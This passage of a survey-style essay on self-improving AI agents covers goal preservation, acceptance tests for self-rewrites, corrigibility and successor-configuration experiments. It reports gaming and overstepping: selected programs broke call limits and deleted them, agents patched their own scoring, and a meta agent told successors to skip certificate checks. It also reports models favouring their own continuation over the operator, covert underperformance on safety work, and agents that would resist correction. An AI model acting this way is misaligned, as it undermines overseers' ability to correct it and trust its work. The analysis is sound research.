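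Another commenter cited the theorems by Everitt and colleagues and suspected that Southan was describing an agent that either ignored the future or judged it by a later goal. Southan denied both and said that the paper claims only that an agent would not be irrational to abandon its goal, and doesn't predict what an AI will do. Southan also found it plausible that real AI systems will have preferences that lead them to protect their goals, but thought this would depend on how people build them.

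For Everitt and colleagues, a realistic agent keeps its goals because it scores every future step by its present utility function. Their work doesn't show that all rational agents must score the future this way. An agent that scores each step by whatever utility function it has at the time is no safer, since it will look for goals that are easy to satisfy. Omohundro's argument was meant to apply to almost any intelligent agent, but it needs the extra premise that the agent scores the future by its present utility function.

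### Four imperfect agents

The realistic agent must also be a perfect optimizer, which finds the best available action in every situation. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, keep the rest of the model and examine four ways of falling short:

- The agent sometimes makes a choice worth up to ε less than the best one, counting all the discounted utility that follows.
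- It chooses perfectly, but its utility function is off by up to ε at any step.
- It chooses perfectly, but its probabilities for the next observation are off by up to ε.
- It chooses perfectly, but it discounts the future more heavily than it should.

They ask how much value the agent can lose from some later step t onward, after t − 1 chances to rewrite itself. For the three agents that choose perfectly, the answer doesn't depend on t.

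An error of ε in the utility function reduces the agent's discounted utility by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.01, that is 0.2 out of a possible 10. In the worst case, one action is worth 1 at every step and another is worth 0.98, but the agent values both at 0.99. It may then take the worse action forever and lose 0.02 each time. In a similar example with random errors, the average total loss is 0.05.

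Errors in the agent's beliefs can do more harm because they compound. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 1 at every step until something breaks, and nothing after that. One action never breaks anything, and another has a 2% chance of breaking something each time. An agent that believes both have a 1% chance may always take the risky one, which loses it about 1.5 of the 10 in expected discounted utility it would get from the safe one. Belief errors of this size can reduce its expected utility by at most about 1.65.

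A loss that doesn't grow can still be large from the start. Suppose an agent is too impatient, with a discount factor γ of 0.9 when the right one is 0.99. At 0.9, the next seven steps make up slightly more than half the value of the whole future, so the agent would prefer seven perfect steps followed by nothing to seven empty steps followed by perfect ones forever. At 0.99, the whole future is worth 100, and that choice gives up about 93 to gain about 7.

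### How a loss of 0.01 becomes a loss of 10

The agent that chooses imperfectly is different. The value it can lose, counted from step t, is at most

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

A loss of δ counted from step t is a loss of γ^(t−1)·δ counted from step 1. The agent's first choice was within ε of the best, so γ^(t−1)·δ can't exceed ε, which means δ is at most ε/γ^(t−1). The loss δ also can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), the most value there is to lose.

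Tětek and colleagues also construct an agent that comes close to the bound. It has a long series of policies, each of which installs the next. Each policy takes one of two actions, worth 1 and 0. When γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, the first 66 policies take the action worth 1 and all later policies take the action worth 0.

| Step | Most the agent can lose from here on | What the constructed agent loses |
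|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 23 | 0.10 | 0.097 |
| 45 | 1.03 | 0.98 |
| 66 | 9.4 | 9 |
| 67 | 10 | 10 |

At step 1, the agent knowingly chooses a successor that will eventually lead to a policy that never does anything useful again. It accepts this because that policy is 66 steps away, and losing ten units of utility that far in the future counts for less than 0.01 today, which is within the agent's margin of error.

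An agent that optimized perfectly would have refused the change, even if it discounted the future just as steeply. Discounting makes a distant loss small but never reduces it to zero, and a perfect optimizer rejects any change that its utility function rates as even slightly worse. An agent with a mistaken utility function does the same. It judges every successor by that same function, so the mistake does harm at each step, but the agent never has a reason to make it larger.

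The imperfect agent can pass on a looser standard than its own. Its first policy is at most 0.01 short of the best in any situation. The second may be 0.0111 short, since a loss of 0.0111 that begins one step later counts as 0.01 now. The third may be 0.0123 short, and the 66th may hand over to a successor that loses all the utility. If every policy in the series had to stay within 0.01 of the best, the loss would never exceed 0.01. A fixed policy that meets this standard in every situation doesn't deteriorate either.

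If the agent is more careful, with ε ten times smaller, the bound still reaches its maximum by step 89, instead of step 67. For a more patient agent, with γ at 0.99 and ε at its original fraction of the maximum, the bound doesn't reach its maximum until step 689.

An observer might have no warning, because the constructed agent earns full utility for 66 steps before it fails. In this example, the value lost from the future grows exponentially as the failure gets nearer, but the agent's behavior doesn't get worse before it fails.

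### How much the bound depends on its assumptions

Tětek and colleagues study worst cases because they want to know when somebody could guarantee an agent's behavior. The agent they construct therefore makes the most harmful mistakes its margin of error allows, and they don't predict that every imperfect agent will decline like this. An agent that made random mistakes might waste a little utility at each step and never install a useless successor. Tětek and colleagues suspect that more realistic models of error would also produce exponential decline, perhaps much more slowly, but they leave the probabilities to later work.

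Even the bound is an average over possible outcomes. In an example adapted from the paper, an agent with an ε of 0.01 could install a successor that fails forever if a one-in-a-thousand event happens at the first step, and otherwise works perfectly. If the event happens, the loss is close to the maximum from the second step onward.

The agent can also make any change to itself at any time. This assumption makes the theorem about realistic agents more reassuring, because an agent that refuses harmful changes when every change is possible will also refuse them when only a few are. But it makes the constructed agent less realistic, since a program that can edit only its prompts, for example, may be unable to create a successor that works for 65 more steps and then stops. Tětek and colleagues reply that, given enough time, an agent in a complicated world might turn a limited ability to change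 itself into a nearly unlimited one.

Discounting is the most important factor here. If the agent's designers cared as little about step 67 as its discount factor implies, they would have lost less than 0.01 and would have no reason to object. The decline is a problem for designers who care about the distant future but gave the agent a discount factor for convenience, perhaps because planning far ahead takes too much computation. By the same short proof, an agent that gave equal weight to each of a fixed number of steps could never lose more than ε, however often it rewrote itself.

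The agent does not reason about its own error either. Tětek and colleagues doubt that, within their model, knowing it could be wrong by 0.01 would help by making the agent warier of rewriting itself, because its reasoning about its error would be subject to the same error. They suggest looking at agents that can reason about their own limits more accurately than about the rest of the world.

The reassuring figure of 0.2 for a mistaken utility function assumes that the function is never off by more than 0.01, even in situations that the agent seeks out because it overrates them. *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (2025) models the opposite case, in which an agent improves itself by an internal score that matches the true score less well as the agent optimizes. The match worsens at a rate proportional to how fast the agent is changing, and once it falls below a threshold, the model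 no longer guarantees that a typical update helps. This rate is a heuristic and not a theorem, but measures do tend to become less reliable as someone tries harder to maximize them. As a remedy, the paper suggests bringing in new human data, stronger teachers or better checks from outside the agent.

### When somebody else can step in

Tětek and colleagues leave out any mechanism for correcting the agent from outside. Everitt and colleagues had already explained why adding one is hard. If the designers got the utility function wrong and try to replace it, a realistic agent will resist, just as Omohundro's chess robot would. An agent that is supposed to learn its utility function over time may rewrite itself to stop learning. It may even stop exploring, since trying unfamiliar actions usually means giving up some utility now. So the same foresight that keeps a realistic agent from ruining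 itself also leads it to prevent its designers from correcting its errors.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to turn any goal that assigns no value to its own survival into a new goal under which the agent accepts updates. The agent can otherwise act just as it would have under the old goal, so it loses no performance. This works if the world responds to both goals in the same way, apart from how likely each goal is to survive. That condition would fail if a predictor read the agent's code and exploited agents that accept updates.

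An agent can also lose the ability to learn without intending to. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies an agent that makes any change it can prove will immediately raise its utility. In one example, a program learns to sort numbers into two classes using the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of higher degree always fits the existing data at least as well, so the agent may keep raising the degree. If nothing limits the degree, the program can eventually fit any pattern of labels, and a good fit is then no evidence that it will classify new numbers correctly.

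Wang and colleagues prove that the usual guarantees about learning from examples hold if and only if there is a limit on the complexity of the whole set of versions the agent could turn itself into. Limiting the complexity of each version separately is not enough. They propose accepting a change only if it improves results on separate data by a set margin and stays under a cap on complexity. With high probability, every accepted change is then a real improvement. These requirements also limit the number of changes. If the agent starts with an error rate of 30%, the best achievable rate is 10% and the margin is one percentage point, it can make at most 20 changes.

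The agent must not be able to relax these requirements, and it may have an incentive to, since they block changes that would raise its utility. Whatever protects the requirements then needs protection itself, and Wang and colleagues don't claim to have solved this regress. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) builds on their analysis to argue that correcting an agent's behavior isn't enough if the agent still controls how it learns, because after enough changes it may no longer be able to learn from the corrections.

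*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows what outside checks can achieve when they hold. A harness is the set of prompts, code and tools around a language model. The agent in the paper rewrites its harness while the model stays the same. Before a change takes effect, a fixed rule compares the new agent with the old one on a sample of users' tasks, weighing the gain on tasks where the old agent failed against the possible loss on tasks where it succeeded.

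Suppose the agent fails at 20% of its tasks, and the rule allows its average score on the others to shift by up to 0.02. In the worst case that shift lowers the overall score by 0.016, so the gain on the failed tasks must raise it by more than 0.016 plus an allowance for sampling error. Cai and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the total improvement over many rounds is at least the sum of the improvements the rule guaranteed. Unlike the constructed agent's tolerance, this one can't loosen from one round to the next, because every successor has to pass the same test and the test doesn't discount distant harms.

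This caution eventually stops progress. An agent that fails at only 1% of its tasks can gain at most 0.01, but the rule requires a gain of more than 0.0198, so it would reject even a perfect repair. Cai and colleagues describe another rule that uses each candidate's measured losses. It can approve smaller gains, but it needs more testing as the gains shrink. They also construct a case in which the first change improves the agent but leaves it unable to produce another improvement.

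Their guarantee assumes that the tasks and scoring stay the same, and that the score is what the users care about. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that an agent that can revise its improvement process may also revise the criteria for accepting changes, so someone has to recheck any earlier guarantee.

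## Coding agents that edit their own programs and keep what scores higher

Many coding agents now run a loop like the one Cai and colleagues analyze. A solver does tasks, and a proposer, usually a language model, uses the results to suggest a change to the solver's code, prompts or tools. An acceptance test determines whether the change stays, and the next round starts from whichever version was kept. The test is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks scored automatically, and the simplest rule is to keep any version that scores higher.

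These agents use an acceptance test as their decision rule, rather than proving theorems about their successors or comparing theories of rational choice. The test can go wrong if a version scores well by luck or if the benchmark rewards something other than what its designers wanted.

### A program that improves its own improver

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) started with a short program called an improver. It takes a program and a score function, prompts a language model for better versions of the program, and returns the version with the highest score. They then gave the improver its own code to improve, and scored each new improver by the average score of the programs it produced for a practice task.

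In that task, a hidden rule labels each string of ten bits by whether certain positions contain an odd or even number of ones. Some of the labels are wrong, and the program has to predict the labels of new strings. With GPT-4 as the language model, the first improver averaged about 61%, and the average rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. One of the better improvers also beat the original on five tasks that were new to it. The gap was large on a set of logic puzzles (75.1% against 21.2%) but small on an assignment problem (22.1% against 20.6%).

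With the weaker GPT-3.5, the same loop made the improver worse. The improver's average started slightly higher, at 65%, but then fell, and only 12% of 25 runs gained three points or more. The average also declined with Mixtral, an open model, but more slowly because most of Mixtral's changes were harmless. GPT-3.5 sometimes proposed strategies such as replacing random bits of text in a program. The short programs for the practice task often still worked after such changes, but the improver's longer code tended to break. The improver also contains the code that compares candidates, so a bad rewrite can make the next round's comparisons less reliable. In some runs the loop selected an improver that returned its input program unchanged, and progress stopped.

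The first improver's instructions limited how often a program could call the language model. When nothing enforced the limits, most of GPT-4's early programs obeyed them, but the few that didn't scored higher, so the improver selected those. Later rewrites often deleted the limits, supposedly to simplify the code.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system that keeps an archive of coding agents. The system relies on benchmark scores, whereas the original Gödel machine needed proofs. In each round, it picks some of the agents to rewrite their own code. It tests each new agent on ten programming tasks and, if the agent does well enough, on 50 more. Every new agent that runs properly joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent, because a weak version may have strong descendants.

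*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports results on Polyglot, a programming benchmark. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used to guide the search, up from 14.0% for the first agent. On the full benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The first agent scored about the same on both sets, so the later gap of seven points probably comes from choosing agents by their results on those 50 tasks.

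Zhang and colleagues use a similar rule to pick parents in their own system, and it can favor an agent that scores far below the best. An agent's weight is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with its score, divided by one more than its number of working children. Suppose the three best agents average 34%. An agent that scores 34% and has four working children has a weight of 0.5/5, or 0.10. An agent that scores only 14% but has no children has a weight of 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick it.

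The designers also prevented the agent from editing the step in which a language model read the record of a task the agent had attempted and proposed a way to make the agent a better programmer. The design relies on the assumption that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at reprogramming itself.

### Better workers and better improvers

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Improves, Who Drives It* that a series of better agents doesn't show that the process producing them has improved. The same process can keep producing better agents, just as a carmaker can make better cars every year without getting better at designing them.

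Zhang and colleagues tried to improve both with a hyperagent, a single program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that rewrites the whole program, including itself. The main experiments used a fixed language model, tasks, scoring, number of rounds and rule for picking parents. On Polyglot, the hyperagents' score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain close to that of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Their accuracy at predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper rose from 0% to 71%, and their score for writing reward functions to train a simulated robot rose from 0.060 to 0.372.

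The first of those zeros exaggerates the gain, because the initial agent failed to give its answers in the required format and some of the improvement came from learning to do so. When the researchers rewrote the Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed instructions by hand for the two new domains, it reached 59% and 0.348, which was not a statistically significant difference from the hyperagents.

In a separate experiment to isolate the meta agent, Zhang and colleagues gave hyperagents that had developed on tasks involving papers and robots a new task, grading solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. They froze the meta agent and let it produce new task agents for 50 rounds.

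| What they moved to the new job | Median gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither part | 0 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both parts | 0.63 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent, so in this case the improver had itself improved. The meta agents had learned to track scores from one version to the next and to keep notes on what earlier changes had done. In one note, a meta agent recorded that the latest paper reviewer accepted 94% of papers and that its accuracy had dropped from 61% to 52%. The agent attributed this to an over-correction in the previous round, and the next rewrite added stricter grounds for rejection.

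The advantage was mostly a head start. After 200 rounds in which the meta agents could keep changing, the transferred hyperagents reached 0.64 and those that started from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Seven accepted rewrites in eight days

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop called AIDE², in which one agent rewrote the code of another that does machine learning research. The rewriting agent could change how the research agent searched for solutions, what it remembered and which answer it submitted. The language models, spending limits, tasks and the rule of keeping whatever got the highest grade stayed fixed.

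The research agent saw one set of scores while it worked, but the acceptance test graded its answers on data the agent never saw. Across three runs, about a quarter of the rewrites that the test graded and rejected had beaten the current agent on the visible scores. In the main run, the loop tried 99 rewrites in eight days and accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778.

The researchers then compared versions on four benchmarks they had not used for selection. The comparison also included an agent their company had developed by hand over two years.

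| Benchmark | First version | Step 47 | Step 85 | Hand-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (algorithm contests) | 1536 | 1713 | 1790 | 1511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning contests) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (research code) | 15.0 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| WeatherBench 2 (forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The gains clearly carried over, even to weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the selection tasks. Most of them came by step 47. The loop accepted two more rewrites after that, but only the algorithm contests show a further gain that is large compared with the measurement error.

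The new code also helped other language models. On ALE-Bench, the small Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 with the final version, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 with the first version on the same budget. On MLE-Bench, however, the final version made no clear difference to Fable 5.

The acceptance test grades a whole program, so useless parts can survive alongside useful ones. For example, the final agent contains a rule meant to stop it from submitting a solution that scored high by luck. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule over the held-out runs, it never changed which solution the agent chose.

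The hand-built agent ran the outer loop throughout and produced all seven rewrites, so these are improvements in the worker. To test whether the improver could improve too, the researchers put the agent from step 47 in charge of the rewriting and compared it with the hand-built agent in three 50-step runs each. The final grades averaged 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. The step-47 agent seemed to reach that level in about half as many steps, but Srikanth and colleagues consider the test inconclusive, and more runs would have been too expensive.

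### Whether a good score predicts good descendants

Most of these systems choose which agent to build on largely by its benchmark score. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) checked how well such scores predict how much an agent can still improve. For two earlier systems, one of them the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was only between 0.27 and 0.44. An agent with a mediocre score could have much better descendants than one with an excellent score.

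Their alternative judges an agent by its whole family. Suppose agent A passes 30 of 50 tests and its two children pass 10 of 50 each. Agent B passes 25, but its two children pass 30 each. A has the better score, but its family has passed 50 of 150 tests and B's has passed 85, so the new system favors building on B. This measure correlated with later improvement at 0.78 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, and at 0.63 on Polyglot.

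The measure depends on an agent's family record, so it provides little information about a new agent that has no family yet. Even so, it made the search more efficient. On SWE-bench Verified, the system's best agent solved 56.7% of the tasks, compared with 53.3% and 50% for the best agents from the two earlier systems, though one of those systems broke down after using less than half its computing budget.

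### The luckiest of twenty candidates

Even an honest score on a suitable benchmark can mislead when a loop picks the highest of many. Suppose a proposer writes 20 new versions of an agent, none of which makes any real difference. Each has a true success rate of 60%, and the loop tests each on 100 tasks. The standard deviation of a single score is

√(0.6 · 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049

or about 4.9 percentage points. The highest of 20 such scores lies on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, which is 9 points. The winner will therefore score around 69%, and the loop will record a large improvement where there was none.

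If 69% becomes the score to beat, the loop will reject most real improvements. A version with a true success rate of 65% would beat it only about one time in six. If the loop instead retests the current agent on new tasks each round, the agent's score will fall back to about 60%, but the loop can then accept harmful changes. A version whose true success rate is 2 points lower will still score higher about 36% of the time.

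Larger tests help, but slowly. With 1,000 tasks, the luckiest of the 20 would still look about 3 points better than it is. This error matters because late improvements tend to be small. In AIDE², the seven accepted rewrites raised the grade by an average of about 0.011 each, and Srikanth and colleagues describe gaps of 0.004 to 0.007 between versions as small compared with the variation from run to run. They warn that a single falsely accepted rewrite can misdirect the rest of the search, since every later rewrite builds on it.

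Tětek and colleagues' constructed agent got worse because its tolerance for bad successors grew from one round to the next. An agent can also get worse without such growth, because a test that is equally strict in every round can still keep letting through harmful changes that score well by luck.

### A test that bets against the new version

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, ran a self-improving agent for 30 rounds on three benchmarks with two language models. They used 300 separate tasks to find out which accepted changes had really helped. When the agent accepted every change that scored higher, about 46% of the accepted changes hadn't helped.

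The damage tends to come late. A crude agent is easy to improve, so early gains are large compared with the noise. As the agent gets better, real improvements become rarer but lucky scores stay just as common, so they account for more of the changes the test accepts. On HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require facts from several documents, one model's agent improved quickly and then lost part of its gain.

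Their own test, TRUST, treats each comparison as a series of bets. It runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and starts with an evidence score of 1. After each task, it multiplies the score by a factor that depends on which version did better. The factors below assume pass-or-fail tasks, a moderate bet size, and a tolerated loss of 10 percentage points, the value Gao and colleagues used.

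| Result on one task | Evidence multiplied by |
|---|---|
| New version passes, old version fails | 1.61 |
| Same result for both | 1.06 |
| New version fails, old version passes | 0.50 |

If the new version is really worse by 10 points or more, these factors average at most 1, so the evidence doesn't tend to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. The test accepts the new version as soon as the evidence crosses a threshold. If the tasks run out first, the old version stays.

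The threshold depends on an error budget, which Gao and colleagues set at 0.30 for the whole run. Divided equally over 30 rounds, it allows an error chance of 0.01 in the first round, so the evidence must reach 100, which ten wins without a loss would achieve. After one acceptance, the same share of the budget allows an error chance of 0.02, and the threshold drops to 50. The threshold can drop because the test limits the proportion of bad changes among the accepted ones, not the chance of ever accepting a bad one. A language model can also assign more of the budget to changes that look promising, if it does so before the test. If the model judges badly, the loop may miss improvements, but the limit on errors still holds.

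Gao and colleagues compared TRUST with simple acceptance and with three stricter tests. These are averages over the six combinations of benchmark and model:

| Acceptance test | Final gain (points) | Accepted changes that didn't help | Real improvements accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any higher score | 23.6 | 45.6% | 51% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% | 14% |
| Limits errors in each round separately | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8% |
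| Limits the chance of any error in the run, first version | 2.8 | 0% | 1% |
| Limits the chance of any error in the run, second version | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The last two tests are so strict that the agent hardly ever changes. It resembles the cautious chooser who keeps its rule forever, except that here the caution comes from a lack of evidence. Simple acceptance let in many more harmful changes than TRUST but ended only about one point behind, because it also accepted far more of the good ones. It finished ahead in two of the six combinations. The case for TRUST is stronger when an agent is in use while it improves. With TRUST, the worst fall from an earlier peak averaged 0.05 points, compared with 5 points for simple acceptance.

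### What the guarantee assumes

Gao and colleagues prove that the expected proportion of unacceptable changes among those accepted will not exceed the error budget. With their settings, on average no more than 30% of accepted changes will lower the score by 10 points or more. A change that lowers it by 9 points doesn't count as an error, so an agent could in theory get steadily worse without violating the guarantee. A rewrite that has no effect can also pass, since ties count slightly in its favor and 86 in a row would bring the evidence to 100. The measured results are much better than the theorem guarantees.

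The proof also needs an assumption about reused tasks. The loop has only 200 tasks for its tests, so later rounds repeat many of them after the proposer has seen feedback from earlier rounds. The proposer may then come up with changes that suit only those tasks. TRUST corrects for this by requiring a slightly better result on tasks that it may have used before. With the correction that Gao and colleagues chose, a version that is truly 10 points worse must still look at least 8 points worse on the repeated tasks. If reuse inflates new versions' scores by more than the correction allows, the guarantee fails, and Gao and colleagues don't have a method for working out the right correction from data.

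On HotpotQA with one of the models, 23% of accepted changes were unhelpful without the correction, and none were with a correction three times the usual size. But a correction that is too large makes the test reject more good changes.

### When the benchmark measures the wrong thing

A statistical test can distinguish luck from a real difference in score, and with the right correction it can account for repeated tasks. But it doesn't test whether the score is worth raising. Zelikman and colleagues once used a score function that counted how many of a program's predictions matched the correct labels. One program returned its predictions in an unexpected format, so the function counted the same answers many times and reported an accuracy of more than 1,000%. Even with scores capped at 100%, that program would have won nearly every comparison. Testing it on more tasks would only have strengthened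 the statistical case for keeping it.

To catch this kind of error, researchers have to measure something other than the score. Srikanth and colleagues did this with kernels, small programs that carry out one operation on a graphics chip. Their agents tried to make kernels run faster in an isolated speed test. The researchers then put the same kernels into real training runs and counted how often a kernel crashed or lost more than half of its speed advantage. This happened in 55% of 38 cases for the first agent, 39% for the hand-built agent and 32% for the final agent. The loop had never selected for speed gains that carried over to real training, so this result wasn't guaranteed, and 38 cases is a small sample. But it is evidence that selecting by score doesn't always make agents better at exploiting the score.

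The same run shows how hard it is to keep the test separate from the agent. One task's scoring script had a bug that made every test case fail if a single one did. The final agent included a patch that prevented this. The repair was sensible, but it could raise the agent's score without making the agent better at research. An agent that can change its own scoring in this way could presumably also damage it.

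Even an accurate score can fail to show what has improved. In *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, Lu (2026) used a simple program that repairs small logic circuits. When the program learned from its failed attempts, it needed about 10 checks to find a repair instead of 1,094, but it could still repair only the same 2,187 circuits. Under an older rule that restricted which parts it could edit, it could repair only 81, and better searching could not have added more. On a benchmark with a time limit, finding repairs faster and being able to repair more circuits might look the same. The difference matters for self-improving agents because they also have parts they can't edit, and better proposals won't help if the flaw is in one of those parts.

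Errors that a benchmark rewards can persist after the benchmark changes. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on hyperagents. Some of the benchmark's tasks involved websites with self-signed security certificates, which a careful program would refuse to trust. In response, the meta agent added a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code even for ordinary tasks that did not require it. They continued to do so after the researchers let them evolve further on a clean benchmark.

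## Language models given a say over their successors

Most coding loops leave the final decision on a change to an acceptance test. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) instead asked five models to decide how to configure a hypothetical successor. They compared the answers before and after training that told each model what the word "I" refers to.

The models were gpt-oss-120b, Muse-Glimmer-30B, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B-it. Hao and Ho trained five copies of each model, each on a different conception of what the model is. The training used 1,200 short exchanges per conception, in which a user asks about the model's identity. Under the conception called Weights, for example, the model learned to answer that it is its exact parameters and ends when no copy of them exists. Another language model checked that none of the exchanges expressed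 a wish, an intention or a value judgment, so they described what the model is without saying that it should want to survive.

### Configuring a successor

In the main scenario, the operator has asked the model to develop a more capable successor on its own. The model will retire when the successor goes online, though a backup will remain. The successor does not yet have an objective, preferences or a clear idea of itself. The model chooses whether to train it to see itself as the model's continuation, as a separate individual that puts instructions from the model and its backup above the operator's, or as a separate individual that takes its instructions from the operator.

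| Conception | What "I" refers to | Continuation | Subordinate to the old model | Follows the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 4% | 0% | 96% |
| Weights | The exact parameters | 11% | 4% | 85% |
| Instance | This running process | 10% | 4% | 86% |
| Family | The whole model series | 48% | 8% | 43% |
| Goal | The objective it pursues | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| Preference | Its stable preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% |

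These figures are averages over the five models. With the Family, Goal and Preference conceptions, each model chose continuation in 29% to 60% of its answers. Hao and Ho attribute the pattern to whether a successor can be the same self. A new model has new parameters and runs as a new process, but it belongs to the same series and may inherit the old model's goal or preferences.

In another scenario, the model prepares training data that will influence how its successor thinks of itself. The data contain six equal groups of examples, each expressing a different conception of itself, and the model may increase one group to half of the data. The trained models increased the group that matched their own conception in 67% to 88% of answers. Models with the Instance conception did so 69% of the time, although they held that no successor could be the same individual.

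The training also changed how often the models approved their own shutdown, including the deletion of their parameters. Models with the Weights conception approved in 74% of answers if an identical system would take over, but in only 18% if the replacement was unrelated. The base models approved in 47% and 58% of answers, respectively.

The evidence that models became more protective of their goals is weaker. Averaging the results for the individual models, those with the Goal conception rejected a new objective 69% of the time, and so did the base models. The argument that agents protect their goals would predict some resistance in both groups, but training a model to identify with its goal didn't add to it on average. (The base version of gpt-oss declined to answer most of these questions, so its figures are uncertain.)

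### From answers to conduct

In Hao and Ho's scenario, the operator asks the model for a successor and lets it choose the configuration. Hao and Ho describe choosing continuation as going against the operator's instruction, but the operator gives no such instruction. The continuation option also doesn't specify whose instructions the successor will follow, so the successor might still obey the operator. Only the subordinate option explicitly puts the old model above the operator, and its share never exceeded 17% on average.

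The results for the Family conception also have an innocent explanation. Those models had learned that "I" includes the successors in their series, and the other two options contradicted this by describing the successor as a separate individual. This doesn't explain the Goal and Preference results as easily, because the successor had no goal or preferences at that point.

A third scenario was meant to show whether the models wanted to continue themselves or only to spread their beliefs about identity. The model decided whether its successor would inherit what it identified with, and whether to train the successor to identify with that too. Models with the Family, Goal and Preference conceptions chose inheritance in 94% to 98% of answers, which Hao and Ho interpret as a wish to continue themselves. But the base models also passed on their preferences in 98% of answers.

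Hao and Ho also asked three of the models to configure a successor for an unrelated system. The trained versions of gpt-oss and Gemma preserved that system's characteristics about as often as their own. With the Preference conception, Muse passed on its own preferences in 95% of answers but the unrelated system's in 72%. A general habit of making new versions resemble old ones would explain much of this behavior, even if the models had no concern for survival.

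The experiment shows that a small amount of training about identity can change a model's stated choices about its successor, even when the training doesn't mention successors or values. The models had no tools and answered single hypothetical questions from a fixed list of options, so the results don't show what they would do with real control over a training run. Hao and Ho also trained each version only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between training runs. A model's conduct can also differ from what it reports. In November 2026, OpenAI found in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so.

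### Models that step back from a plan

Two years earlier, in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model's alignment must be reflectively stable before people can safely delegate research to it. They thought long projects require a model to notice when a plan is failing and reconsider the aims behind it. They worried that a model that became good at this might reconsider its highest aims too. If it would reject those aims on reflection, it would behave well only until it examined them.

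They tested two parts of this argument on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. In one experiment, the models had to start solving quadratic equations by factoring, although the equations didn't factor neatly. The researchers interrupted them at intervals and asked whether they should change their method. GPT-4 became more likely to say yes shortly before it switched to the quadratic formula, while GPT-3.5-turbo showed no such pattern. This suggests that the more capable model reconsidered its plan at more appropriate times.

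In the other experiment, the models chose between pairs of cards from the game Dominion. Some of their preferences formed cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. When the researchers pointed out a cycle and asked whether to remove it, GPT-4 always said yes and GPT-3.5-turbo did not.

Lucassen and colleagues concluded that preference instability increased with capability. Their data are more ambiguous, because GPT-4 initially had far fewer preference cycles. It was, however, more willing to revise an inconsistent preference after someone pointed it out. Such revisions could undermine alignment if the model's good behavior depended on the inconsistency, but in a card game they look more like correcting a mistake. Both models are now several generations old, and the experiments didn't test whether either would give up a goal that its designers wanted it to keep.

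### Twenty rounds of revised answers

Newer experiments follow models through a series of changes. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* cites one of them as evidence that alignment can shift over a limited number of updates, and says the effect of longer sequences is still unknown. In that experiment, reported in *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026), the model Qwen3-8B worked on 189 tasks for up to 20 rounds each, with the tasks split equally among programming, mathematics and factual questions. After each round, feedback on the answer went into a new prompt, and the model tried again.

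The drift index compares each answer with the first one in meaning, vocabulary, format and statistical distribution. It averaged 0.32 for programming, 0.33 for mathematics and 0.35 for factual questions, all below the alarm threshold of 0.44. The index rose at first and leveled off after three to five rounds. Over whole runs, drift increased on 68 tasks and stayed flat or decreased on 121.

The quality score rose from 0.67 to 0.80 for programming, but only from 0.68 to 0.70 for factual questions. The factual answers also contained 170 violations of the experiment's rules, more than half of them fabrications, while the programming and mathematics answers contained none.

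These results provide little evidence about whether the model's aims changed. Sahoo and colleagues describe changing the prompts but not retraining the model, and correcting a wrong answer can raise the index as much as spoiling a right one. A run was also supposed to stop when the index passed 0.44, which helps keep the average below that level. The study had no comparison group without these safeguards, so it is hard to tell how much drift they prevented. The paper also gives two incompatible figures, 27.5% and 91.5%, for the share of tasks that settled within the limit.

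### Models that rewrite their own instructions

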